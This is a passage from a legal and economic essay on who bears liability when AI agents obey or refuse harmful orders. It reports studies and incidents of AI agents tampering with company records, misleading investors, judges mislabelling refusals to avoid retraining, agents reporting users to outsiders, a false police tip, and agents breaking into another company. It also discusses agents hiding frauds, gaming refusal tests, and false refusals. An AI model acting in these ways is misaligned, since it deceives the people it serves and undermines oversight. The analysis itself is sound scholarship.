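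Read literally, the defence also requires only discovery, so a company could find that its agent obeys discriminatory orders, change nothing and still claim the defence. A court would probably resist that reading, because knowingly carrying on is evidence of the intent that the law prohibits.

The 60-day period further weakens the reason to buy a conscientious agent in advance, since a company can use an obedient one until the attorney general writes to it. Refusals become useful then, because to cure a violation the company has to document what it did and change its policies to prevent another. Replacing the agent with one that refuses the same order in tests would be good evidence of both.

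Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a stricter defence. According to IRMI, which publishes information on insurance and risk management, a company had to cure the violation as well as discover it, and otherwise comply with recognised standards such as NIST's risk framework. Colorado repealed the act before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

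The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters. It has no framework defence, and complying with it is "not a defense" to breaking other laws. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed, but the attorney general can skip this period for knowing or repeated violations.

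A conscientious agent could still help a deployer in a discrimination case, because courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. A deployer that chose an agent for its record of refusing discriminatory orders should look less at fault than one that never checked the agent's record. Developers also have to tell deployers about known risks and limitations, which would seem to include a tendency to obey such orders.

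Under these provisions, the developer is not liable if a manager orders discrimination that the developer neither intended nor marketed its system for, so the deployer bears the whole loss. This probably makes an agent's refusal of such orders more valuable than the repealed defence would have, because a company could have met much of that defence with tests and documents.

### The UK offence of failing to prevent fraud

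The UK comes closer to rewarding refusals directly. Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organisation commits a crime if an employee, or another person acting for it, commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. A large organisation is one that meets at least two of these conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. The offence took effect on 1 September 2025 and carries an unlimited fine, according to the law firm Birketts.

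If a manager at a large British alarm company has an agent quote an invented fee, the manager commits the fraud, and the company can be guilty even if no director knew. The Home Office's *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a salesperson mis-sells products to earn more commission. Because the commission depends on sales that benefit the company, prosecutors can infer that the salesperson also intended to benefit the company.

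An agent that refuses such orders fits the Act's definition of prevention procedures, which are those designed to stop people associated with the organisation from committing fraud. This would matter most if the manager got round the refusal, for instance by telling an employee to make the call, because the company could then present the agent as one of its precautions.

The agent would rarely be enough on its own, because the guidance also recommends risk assessment, training, whistleblowing channels and regular review. The company has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures were reasonable for its own risks, and even strict compliance with the guidance is not a safe harbour.

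Several parts of the guidance could nevertheless encourage a large company to choose a conscientious agent. It recommends that senior managers commit to rejecting fraud even if this loses short-term business. It also recommends that companies consider whether technologies such as AI create opportunities for fraud, and that they record any decision not to guard against a particular risk, along with the name of the person who authorised it. Few executives would want to be on record as approving the purchase of an agent that obeys fraudulent orders.

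What counts as reasonable also depends on how much control the company has over whoever acts for it. A company can control its software more closely than its staff, so a court might come to expect refusals where they are cheap and reliable. For proof, the guidance recommends having people who did not write the prevention plan test it. These testers could give an agent fraudulent orders in the words a manager would use and count how often it complies.

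The offence does not cover cases where the manager only sets a target and the AI agent invents the fee, because section 199 requires a person to commit the underlying fraud, and software is not a person. (An "agent" in the Act is someone like a sales representative with authority to make contracts.) If nobody at the company was dishonest, the company did not fail to prevent a fraud. The offence also exempts most small firms, where the owner is more likely to give the order.

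### Credit at sentencing in the United States

Under US federal law, a company can be guilty of an employee's crime no matter how good its precautions were, but good precautions can reduce the fine. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2013) requires a company seeking this reduction to exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and to promote a culture of ethical and lawful conduct.

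Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2016), a company's fine depends partly on its "culpability score", which starts at five points and falls by three if the company has an effective programme. With no other adjustments, this cuts the recommended fine by 60%, from between one and two times a base amount to between 0.4 and 0.8 times.

The programme must be "generally effective", though failing to prevent the crime in question does not necessarily prove that it wasn't, according to VictimLaw's text of *18 U.S.C. app. § 8B2.1* (2018). This standard suits AI agents well because a company can give an agent hundreds of criminal orders and measure how many it refuses, which it could hardly do with employees. The company would still have to persuade a judge that refusing, say, 80% of them is generally effective, and that the agent was part of a wider programme.

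The credit may be unavailable in the cases where refusals matter most. An article published by the Federalist Society describes restrictions on the credit for companies whose "substantial authority personnel" took part in the crime, and for companies with fewer than 200 employees whose high-level staff took part. A sales manager can count as substantial authority personnel, so a company whose manager orders the lie could lose the credit that its agent would have earned.

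### A proposed offence for harm by AI systems

Both the UK offence and American corporate crime generally require a human wrongdoer, so they don't cover cases where an AI agent chooses criminal means by itself. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a new offence modelled on section 199. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant "developed and deployed" the system, but not that the system knew or intended anything. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

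Slabe responds mainly to the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which was a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. When victims have reasons like this not to sue, damages do little to raise L, but prosecutors can act even if the victim doesn't sue.

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes instead treating an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls and benefits from it. Slabe objects that this would make the company's precautions irrelevant to its guilt and require courts to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harm that are hard to prove. Slabe also rejects strict criminal liability, because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries and could discourage useful work.

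A business that only buys a finished agent seems to fall outside the proposal, since it did not develop the system. The offence would therefore affect deployers mainly by changing the agents developers offer them. Extending it to buyers would influence their choice of agent much more. An alarm company whose agent invented the fee could then no longer defend itself by showing that no employee lied. It would have to prove that it selected and supervised the agent with care, and the agent's good record of refusing would be useful evidence. A single $600 lie would presumably fall below the harm threshold, so legislators would also have to let prosecutors add up losses across customers.

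### Requiring agents to follow the law

Under a defence, deployers can still buy a compliant agent and accept the risk, but a requirement removes that choice. O'Keefe and colleagues would require law-following agents in high-stakes settings instead of "AI henchmen", their term for agents whose loyalty has no legal limits. A law-following agent resembles a conscientious agent, except that it need not refuse harmful orders that are lawful.

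O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue for aligning agents with law rather than with moral values, on the grounds that democratically enacted laws have more legitimacy than a developer's moral views, legal prohibitions tend to be clearer, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean.

Laws impose duties on people and organisations, so strictly speaking an AI agent cannot break them. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) considers two solutions to this problem. One is to ask whether the agent's act would have been illegal if a human had done it. The other, which he prefers, is to impose legal duties on the agent itself without necessarily giving it any rights.

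His main reason is that comparisons with humans will become strained. An agent may copy itself, delegate work to the copies and talk to hundreds of people at once. A jury would struggle to decide whether a human who did the same would have broken the law. The first approach also cannot work for new laws that apply only to AI.

Imposing duties directly on agents would also remove an obstacle to vicarious liability. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and an agent with no duties cannot commit one. If the agent had duties, the alarm company could be liable for a lie its agent invented even if nobody at the company was careless.

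Vicarious liability is still a poor substitute for an agent that obeys the law. It gives a loyal agent a reason to avoid costing its deployer money, but the agent can do that by hiding illegal acts as well as by refusing them. In the worked example, a 12% chance of a successful claim makes the expected award $6,000, against a profit of $5,000. An agent that considered only its deployer's finances would refuse. But if it could reduce that chance below 10%, perhaps by deleting records, going ahead would serve its deployer better. A law-following agent would still refuse, because concealing a fraud does not make it legal. An agent that can estimate its deployer's liability must also be able to judge whether an act is illegal, so it could simply refuse illegal acts.

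Participants at the workshop, which brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge in August 2025, disagreed about whether private companies need this requirement. Some thought that rules adapted from employers' liability or corporate liability could give private deployers adequate incentives. Others were sceptical, partly because they doubted that insurers would price the risk well. Few disputed that liability is weaker for governments.

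The optimists have a good case when victims notice the harm and the company can pay, because employer-style liability would remove much of the advantage of setting an agent a target instead of ordering it to lie. Liability would not help customers who never learn that the fee was invented. For them, requiring agents to refuse is more useful, because it can stop the lie even if nobody would have discovered it.

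Requiring conscientious agents everywhere would also impose costs on harmless companies. In the worked example, switching to such agents costs each deployer about $15,000, and each harmful deployer that switches spares outsiders $4 million, so a requirement is worthwhile if at least one deployer in about 270 is harmful. Developer liability at a uniform price led harmless companies to switch only when more than about one deployer in 40 was harmful. A requirement could therefore do better when harmful deployers are rare, provided it also covers models that anyone can download and retrain.

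The workshop raised other problems. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and agents that obeyed every rule could apply some rules more strictly than legislators ever expected. An agent might also learn to refuse the same request more often from men than from women, because men commit more violent crime. And if an agent had to consult a lawyer about every legal question, it would lose much of its value. These problems are reasons to limit the requirement to clear and serious illegality, which would still include inventing a fee or falsifying safety records.

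### Proving that an agent refuses

Both defences and requirements depend on being able to tell a conscientious agent from one that only appears conscientious. If a company can qualify with a written policy or a good score on a known test, the rule rewards it for having an agent that appears to refuse harmful work, even if the agent doesn't.

Suppose a third agent has excellent documentation and passes the official test, but stops only 10 of the 100 harmful tasks in real use. It costs the deployer the same $15,000 in false refusals and higher prices as the conscientious agent. The table shows the deployer's gain from harmful tasks after subtracting that cost, when each task earns $5,000 and L is 3%.

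| Agent | Gain without a defence | Gain with a complete defence | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | $350,000 | Does not qualify | $5 million |
| Appears to refuse | $300,000 | $435,000 | $4.5 million |
| Conscientious | $55,000 | $85,000 | $1 million |

Without a defence against liability, a deployer does better to buy a compliant agent than one that only appears to refuse harmful work. If the law offers a defence for using agents that refuse, but refusal is badly verified, the agent that only appears to refuse becomes more profitable than either the compliant agent or one that really refuses. The deployer keeps most of the income from harm and is no longer liable for it, so the people harmed lose their claims against the deployer.

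Better verification would disqualify this agent, but the deployer would then return to the compliant agent, since $350,000 is more than $85,000. A defence can make refusals worth buying only if it removes a large enough penalty. Here, an expected fine of more than $295,000 would be enough if using the conscientious agent fully protected the company from the fine, even if the company still had to pay damages.

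The workshop proceedings list five things to check about any AI benchmark: whether its tasks represent real use, how subjective the correct answers are, whether it stays valid over time, whether its contents could leak into training data, and whether anyone can game it. Gaming is a practical concern with agents, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Slabe also cites a METR report that frontier models routinely try to cheat.

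For a legal defence, an adequate test would have to measure at least the following:

- **Harmful orders and harmful means.** The test should include explicit orders to break the law and targets that are easiest to reach by breaking it. Some tasks should become harmful only partway through.
- **Lawful work.** Unlike LARA, the test has to count false refusals too.
- **The agent as the company runs it.** Standing instructions, retraining and access to tools can all change what an agent refuses. A score for the developer's standard version proves little about the alarm company's version, and even that company's own score may become outdated after an update.
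- **What happens after a refusal.** Testers should rephrase the order, split it into innocent-looking steps and check whether staff can simply pass it to another agent.

The testers should be independent of the company and use tasks that neither the developer nor the agent has seen. With 100 harmful orders, they could estimate an 80% refusal rate to within about eight percentage points. About 1,000 lawful tasks would usually be enough to distinguish a false refusal rate of 0.5% from 1.75%, the rate at which the conscientious agent stopped being the better design in the earlier example.

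Another approach is to judge agents by the harm they do. One proposal discussed at the workshop would treat an AI system as unreasonable if it injures people more often than the average for humans and AI systems doing the same kind of work. This standard is harder to game than a test, but it counts only harms that are discovered, so an agent that conceals its frauds well could still meet it.

Inspecting a random sample of completed tasks would catch some hidden harms, but it takes a lot of work when harm is rare. In 1,000 tasks, inspectors would expect to find one harm from the compliant agent and 0.2 from the conscientious one, too few to tell the agents apart. They would need about 20,000 tasks to expect 20 harms from the compliant agent and four from the conscientious one. Planting test orders among the company's ordinary tasks, as shops do with mystery customers, would distinguish the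 agents more clearly and with less work.

Legislators could also scale the defence so that it reduces the deployer's liability for the remaining harms by the share of harmful tasks its agent refuses in these planted tests. The agent that stops only 10% would then bring in about $313,500, less than the compliant agent's $350,000, so deployers would no longer gain by buying it for the defence. Limiting the defence to fines, as the UK offence does, would leave victims' own claims intact.

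## The record of a refusal as evidence for and against the deployer

A deployer that wants credit in court for its agent's refusals needs a record of them, and anyone suing the deployer can use the same record. In a variation on the smoke-detector case, the alarm company is due for a fire-safety audit, and its files are missing records of 40 inspections. The manager assumes that technicians made the visits and forgot the paperwork, so he asks the agent to fill in the entries. The agent declines, telling him that van records show the technicians were elsewhere on those days and that some tenants' detectors may not work. The company's system stores the request, the refusal, the reason and the time. Three months later, a detector in one of the 40 flats fails during a fire, and the injured tenant sues.

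If the manager sent technicians to all 40 flats after the refusal, the log supports the company's claim that it took reasonable care, because it shows that a precaution caught a real problem and somebody acted on it. A jury may also trust the log more than a written policy, since the company created the log before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit. The tenant can still ask why 40 inspections were missing.

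Dropping a request after an agent refuses it does not always prevent harm. When an agent refuses to quote an invented fee, the customer is safe once the manager gives up. But a manager who gives up on having the agent falsify inspections still has unchecked detectors, and the log now proves that he had reason to worry about them.

### Going ahead after a refusal

Suppose instead that the manager typed in the entries himself, or gave the job to a compliant agent. Before the refusal he was careless, because he had assumed something he could easily have checked, but after it he had a specific warning. American courts generally treat people as reckless if they know of a serious risk and consciously disregard it. Unlike ordinary negligence, recklessness can lead to punitive damages.

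The tenant can use the log to show what the manager had read before he went ahead. The hearsay rule, which keeps many out-of-court statements from juries, doesn't bar that use. But the manager would learn very little from a bare "I can't help with that," so the log is much stronger evidence when the agent explains its refusals.

False refusals weaken the evidence. In the worked example, the conscientious agent refuses 80 harmful tasks and about 500 harmless ones, so about six refusals in seven are false. A manager who ignored a refusal could plausibly say he took it for another false alarm. If the false refusal rate fell from 0.5% to 0.05%, most refusals would be justified and this excuse would be less believable.

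Who overrode the refusal also matters. In California, a company owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if someone senior, such as an officer or director, was personally at fault, authorised the conduct or approved it afterwards. The claimant must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A local manager's override may not meet that test. But if the system copies every refusal to head office and nobody there reacts, the tenant can argue that head office approved the override. Sending refusals to senior staff therefore gives a company a better chance to stop the harm, but increases its legal risk if it does nothing.

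A refusal adds most to the case against the deployer when the manager has only set a target. If the agent replies that it cannot keep cancellations below 3% without misleading customers, and the manager gives the same target to another agent, the company can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the lies. It therefore loses much of the legal advantage of setting a target instead of ordering the lies. A refusal adds less when the manager already knows that he is ordering a lie, because it proves that he knew but tells him nothing new.

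### Wilful blindness, disclosure and destroyed logs

After a few unwelcome warnings, the manager might tell the agent to stop explaining its refusals. That could count as wilful blindness, which courts treat much like knowledge. Under the US Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the defendant must have believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning of it. Buying an agent that never objects probably would not meet that test, because a general suspicion that managers might one day order fraud is not a belief about any particular fraud.

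In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other if the request is proportionate. Attorney-client privilege would rarely cover a refusal log, since the agent is not a lawyer and produced the log in the ordinary course of business. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, write that neither a company nor its managers can withhold company records from prosecutors by invoking the right against self-incrimination. One of their examples is Princeton Newport, a trading firm whose records and taped phone calls gave the government evidence against it. The developer may also have a copy of the log, which the tenant could subpoena.

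Companies may routinely delete old records unless a specific duty applies, such as the AI Act's six-month rule. Once a lawsuit is foreseeable, they must keep anything relevant. If a company fails to take reasonable steps to do so and loses electronic records it cannot replace, a federal court can order whatever is needed to repair the harm to the other side's case. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the company. Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. A company that expects trouble can still choose a short retention period before a lawsuit becomes foreseeable.

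Agents can tamper with records too. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, simulated a founder who is closing his startup and wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading figure and replaced the payment in a spreadsheet with a generic reserve. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes to show that the directors had approved the payment. In 20 runs per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never tampered with company records, and DeepSeek V4 did so every time. The researchers were searching for failures and developed the scenario mainly against two models, so the rates are not a fair ranking of the models, but they are reason enough to keep refusal logs where the agent cannot edit them.

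Using another AI system to count refusals is also risky. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused its operator's order on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had followed instructions. They told the judges that a "non-compliant" label would help train such behaviour out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview wrongly labelled the refusals as compliance 86% of the time. The rate was 28% without that statement, and 7% with both the statement and a stricter definition of compliance. A company's refusal statistics could therefore be wrong even if its logs are accurate.

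### Why strict liability can discourage monitoring

The law professor Jennifer Arlen described the underlying problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). She argued that holding a company strictly liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from monitoring them. Monitoring deters some wrongdoing, which reduces what the company expects to pay, but it also produces evidence of the wrongdoing that still occurs, which increases it. For example, a securities firm that records its brokers' calls will prevent some fraud, but the recordings will also be evidence of the fraud it fails to prevent.

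Arlen and Kraakman illustrate this with a company whose employees commit five wrongs if it doesn't monitor them and three if it does. The authorities detect one wrong in five without monitoring and one in two with it. If the penalty for each detected wrong is F, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring. With monitoring, it expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of the monitoring. Raising the penalty does not make monitoring worthwhile, because doubling F doubles the expected penalty in both cases.

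Preventive measures make wrongdoing harder without affecting the chance of detection, while policing measures raise that chance. Strict liability encourages prevention but can discourage policing. A conscientious agent does both, since its refusals prevent harm and its logs are evidence.

Which effect is stronger depends on how often the deployer overrides the agent. In the worked example, the compliant agent completes 100 harmful tasks and the conscientious agent completes 20 if the company respects every refusal. The company would then expect to lose more claims with the conscientious agent only if the logs raised the success rate of claims from 12% to more than 60%. If managers override half of the 80 refusals, 60 harms occur and the break-even rate falls to 20%. If they override all of them, any increase in the success rate makes the company worse off. Arlen's argument is therefore much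 stronger for a company that intends to override its agent's refusals than for one that intends to respect them.

### Lower penalties for companies that detect and report

Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty for any company whose employees commit a wrong, and a lower one if the company monitored properly, investigated, and reported what it found. The high penalty equals the harm divided by the chance of detection without monitoring, and the lower one equals the harm divided by the chance of detection with monitoring.

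If each wrong in the example does $50,000 of harm, the high penalty is $250,000 and the lower one is $100,000. A company that does not monitor expects the authorities to detect one wrong, so it expects to pay $250,000. A company that monitors expects them to detect one and a half, so it expects to pay $150,000. The company therefore gains from monitoring if monitoring costs less than $100,000, which equals the harm from the two wrongs that monitoring prevents.

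Whether a company gains by reporting also depends on how likely the authorities are to find out anyway. A company that has found a wrong nobody else knows about can report it and pay $100,000, or stay silent and risk paying $250,000. Silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is at least 40%. If the chance is lower, the gap between the two penalties has to be wider to make reporting worthwhile.

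The lower penalty should stay above zero. Otherwise, a company that monitors its staff can expand a harmful line of business without paying for the added harm. A complete defence for deployers that buy approved agents has the same weakness.

Employees also have to believe that the company is monitoring them. A company can announce that compliance officers review every refusal, then save money by never opening the log. In the example, once employees believe the announcement and commit only three wrongs, a strictly liable company expects to pay 0.6F if it skips the monitoring and 1.5F plus costs if it monitors. Employees may work this out and ignore the announcement. A lower penalty for real monitoring gives the company a reason to keep its promise. Refusal logs suit this approach because a court can check afterwards who opened each entry and what they did about it.

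Legislators could instead bar refusal logs from evidence. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had a similar privilege for environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman consider such a privilege weaker because it also shields the guilty employee, and because the state then has to impose enormous fines, which some companies could not pay, on the few it catches by other means. Barring refusal logs would also deprive the injured tenant of the best document in the case.

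Their analysis mainly concerns penalties owed to the state. Courts could apply the idea to punitive damages alone, sparing a company from them if it stopped after a refusal and warned the people at risk. The tenant would still receive the same compensation.

### The appeal of an agent that never objects

The deployer that earns $5,000 from each harmful task has an L of 3%. If an overridden refusal doubles the chance of a successful claim and punitive damages triple the award, L rises to 18% for tasks where the deployer overrides a refusal, and its expected payments are $9,000 per task.

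| Deployer's choice | Harmful tasks completed | Deployer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant agent | 100 | $350,000 |
| Conscientious agent, refusals respected | 20 | $55,000 |
| Conscientious agent, refusals overridden without a record | 100 | $333,000 |
| Conscientious agent, refusals overridden on the record | 100 | Loss of $267,000 |

The record of a refusal makes it very expensive for a deployer to buy a conscientious agent for appearances and then override its refusals. Such a deployer buys a compliant agent instead, and outsiders suffer as much harm as before. Treating overridden refusals harshly therefore protects outsiders only from deployers that already own a conscientious agent.

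Honest companies might also avoid the conscientious agent, because a lawyer might later present its false refusals as ignored warnings. The deployer that earns $500 from each harmful task gains about $65,000 by choosing this agent, but the whole gain would disappear if each false refusal added $130 in expected legal costs.

Courts could remove the incentive to buy a silent agent by holding that choice against the deployer. In a negligence case, they can already do this through a claim for negligent selection. That claim would not be enough in a fraud case, because the deployer already owes compensation and a finding of carelessness would add nothing. The choice would have to increase what the deployer pays, for example by counting towards punitive damages. In the example, L would have to reach about 8.9% for deployers that buy silent agents, while staying at 3% for others, before buying the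 conscientious agent made financial sense.

A stronger rule would treat the deployer as if it had received the warnings a reasonably available agent would have given. The deployer would then lose $250,000 by using the compliant agent in the table. To apply this rule, experts could give the original order and the same files to several agents sold at the time and count how often they refused. The rule should apply only when most of them objected, and it should excuse a deployer that had another effective check, such as a separate filter or a human reviewer.

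The law would also need to protect justified overrides. If someone other than the person who gave the order reviews the refusal and records a sensible reason for going ahead, that should count as evidence of care even if the decision turns out to be wrong.

### Agents that report to outsiders

Some agents do more than refuse. In another run of the startup simulation, GPT-5.5 first sent the misleading notice, then found stronger evidence of the founder's fraud and passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. After the founder told it to stop, it wrote to warn investors not to rely on the notice. Lynch and colleagues point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules both call for refusal here, since an agent that is wrong about its user's guilt could do irreversible damage. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a different simulation, in which a fictional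 version of Anthropic's chief executive told Claude to stop warning about a failed safety test. Claude kept warning about it and helped an employee blow the whistle.

Many buyers dislike the idea. In 2025, software developers reacted angrily when an Anthropic researcher described similar behaviour by Claude Opus 4 in tests, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities*. One wrote that "nobody likes a rat" and asked why anyone would want one built in, even if they were doing nothing wrong. Social media posts are weak evidence about purchases, but the objection makes commercial sense because even an innocent deployer has to worry about mistaken reports.

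In October 2026, it came to light that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, though it did not think it had found a crime. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of the incident. The model had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used the police tip form to write that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no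 description.

Anthropic believes that the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and investigators did not follow it up. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police learned of it in the second week of October and called the delay unacceptable. Stanciuc reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force then told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays. That adds pressure to disclose, but Arlen and Kraakman would also want a visible reward for companies that find and report their own incidents.

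Pennsylvania makes it a crime for someone to pretend to give police information about an offence when they know they have none. A person who typed this tip could have been charged with that crime. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so this looks like an example of the gap Weil describes.

Civil liability would depend on the harm. If the tip had named a neighbour and the police had arrested him, he could have sued for defamation or negligence. American states generally protect people who report suspected crimes to the police in good faith, and California denies that protection to anyone who knows a report is false or is reckless about whether it is true. Since an agent's state of mind is hard to establish, a court would probably look at the people who set it up, including whether they foresaw that it might submit forms. Anthropic was both developer and deployer,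 so the incident does not show how to divide such a loss between two companies.

An accurate report can create liability as well. An agent that sends a client's files to a regulator may breach its deployer's duty of confidentiality, and the client could sue the deployer. Whistleblower laws offer little help because they generally protect only people, so they would not stop a company from replacing an agent that reported it with one that does not make reports.

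American law gives banks a more workable arrangement, requiring them to report suspicious transactions to the government and protecting them from liability to customers for doing so. Legislators could create similar channels for agents in areas where reporting duties already exist. Elsewhere, an agent that refuses and alerts a compliance officer inside the company lets the deployer correct a mistake, whether the agent's or its own, and should lose its developer fewer customers than an agent that reports to outsiders.

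### Liability for a wrongful refusal

A deployer that loses business through a false refusal could usually claim only against the developer, under their contract. Customers and outsiders can suffer more serious harm. If the alarm company's agent wrongly classifies a customer's repair request as fraudulent and ignores it, the company may be in breach of its contract with her. If the agent reports the suspected fraud to her landlord, she may have a defamation claim. If it refuses customers of one ethnic group more often than others, the company may be liable for discrimination.

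Stopping partway through a task can be worse than declining at the start. American tort law seldom requires anyone to help a stranger, but a party that starts to protect someone must use reasonable care, especially if others rely on it. If an agent that monitors fire alarms misreads a message and stops responding, tenants could be worse off than if the company had never offered the service.

Refusals can also obstruct people responding to an attack. After Hugging Face detected the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first tried to use Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). If an agent in such an emergency mistook the defenders' work for hacking and refused, the delay could expose many other people's data. A deployer can reduce this risk by testing its agent on emergency work in advance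 and keeping a second agent or a person available to take over.

If courts punished mistaken refusals but rarely punished harmful compliance, developers would have good reason to train their agents to comply. Courts could avoid this by judging a refusal on the information the agent had at the time, and by asking whether the agent explained itself promptly and left the task in a safe state. The log of the refusal would be the main evidence for each.

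## How contracts and insurance pass the loss on

A developer and a deployer can agree in advance how to share a loss. Most deployers do this by accepting the developer's standard business terms, which can override a court's decision about who pays. Suppose the tenant injured in the smoke-detector fire wins $1 million. The court finds the developer 70% at fault and the alarm company 30%, and makes each liable to the tenant for the full amount. The alarm company paid the developer $20,000 in fees over the past year.

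### What developers' terms require

Developers' terms make the deployer responsible for what its agents do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers to supervise agents in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require a deployer to follow a usage policy, take responsibility for all activity under its account and decide when a person should review the agent's work. Anthropic can suspend a deployer that breaks the policy. The threat of suspension deters breaches even if no victim sues, but only if Anthropic notices them and the deployer cannot easily switch to another developer.

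Under the terms, developers and deployers also indemnify each other, but the developers' promises are narrow and the deployers' are much broader. The table combines Anthropic's current terms, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, Google Cloud's service terms and a summary of Google's main agreement by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and summarises them with AI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
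|---|---|---|---|
| Developer covers the deployer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Deployer covers the developer for | Claims related to its inputs or to breaches of the usage policy | Claims related to its inputs and outputs, its applications or breaches of the agreement | Claims arising from its data (which includes outputs), its applications or breaches of the use policy |
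| Cap on most other liability | Last 12 months' fees | Last 12 months' fees | At most $25,000 for preview products |

None of the three developers promises to cover a deployer when an agent injures a tenant or defrauds a customer. In October 2026, Google extended its use restrictions and the deployer's indemnity to cover AI agents explicitly, according to ConductAtlas.

The wording matters most when a manager only sets a target. If the agent invents inspection records to meet it, those records are outputs. Under OpenAI's and Google's terms, the deployer may have to cover claims over false records that none of its staff asked for. Anthropic's clause mentions inputs but not outputs, so Anthropic would have to argue that the claim relates to the instruction that set the target, or that the deployer broke the usage policy.

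Tampering with an agent worsens the deployer's contractual position. OpenAI's agreement forbids bypassing the company's safety measures, so a deployer that tricks an agent out of refusing must indemnify OpenAI for any resulting claims. Google disclaims all liability for models that customers bring to its servers, which would include a downloaded model that a customer had trained to stop refusing.

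### Where the $1 million ends up

Suppose the developer uses terms like Anthropic's. The tenant never agreed to these terms, so they do not limit what the tenant can collect, but they do affect what the two companies can claim from each other afterwards.

If the tenant collects everything from the alarm company, the company could normally recover the developer's $700,000 share from the developer. The cap limits this to the previous year's fees, which were $20,000, and it applies to negligence and product liability claims as well as breach of contract. The alarm company might recover nothing, because the terms also exclude indirect losses, and the developer could argue that compensation paid to an outsider is an indirect loss.

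If the tenant collects everything from the developer, the developer can claim under the alarm company's uncapped indemnity. The manager's order to falsify the records was an input and almost certainly broke the usage policy, so the alarm company could owe the whole $1 million. It would also have to pay for the developer's legal defence and would have the right to control it, so the company that ordered the fraud would be in charge of arguing that the agent was not defective.

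The alarm company could respond that the indemnity excludes losses to the extent they arise from the developer's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement. If selling a defective agent counts as a violation of law, the alarm company would owe only its own $300,000. The exclusion does not mention ordinary negligence. But California law governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, and California courts are reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the indemnified company's own active negligence.

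| How the tenant collects | Alarm company bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
| From both, according to fault | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| From the alarm company, and the cap applies | $980,000 | $20,000 |
| From the developer, and the indemnity applies in full | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| From the developer, and the indemnity excludes the developer's share | $300,000 | $700,000 |

In the worked example, contract terms that make the deployer liable for the whole award would raise L from 3% to 6%. If the deployer had no insurance, L would rise to 12%, above even the higher threshold of 10.4%. These terms may be harsh on small businesses, but they put the loss on the company that chooses the agent. They also weaken the developer's reason to improve the agent. Under the neutrality result, this would not matter if deployers could see how well each agent refuses harmful work and pay accordingly.

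Under an indemnity, the developer can recover only what the deployer is able to pay. If the loss is $1 million and the alarm company has $100,000, the developer has to bear at least $900,000 itself. The result is close to the residual-manufacturer liability that Hay and Spier recommend. The indemnity also affects the deployer's choice of agent only if the deployer knows about it when choosing, and a small firm that accepted the terms without reading them may learn of it only after a lawsuit.

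### When the law overrides the terms

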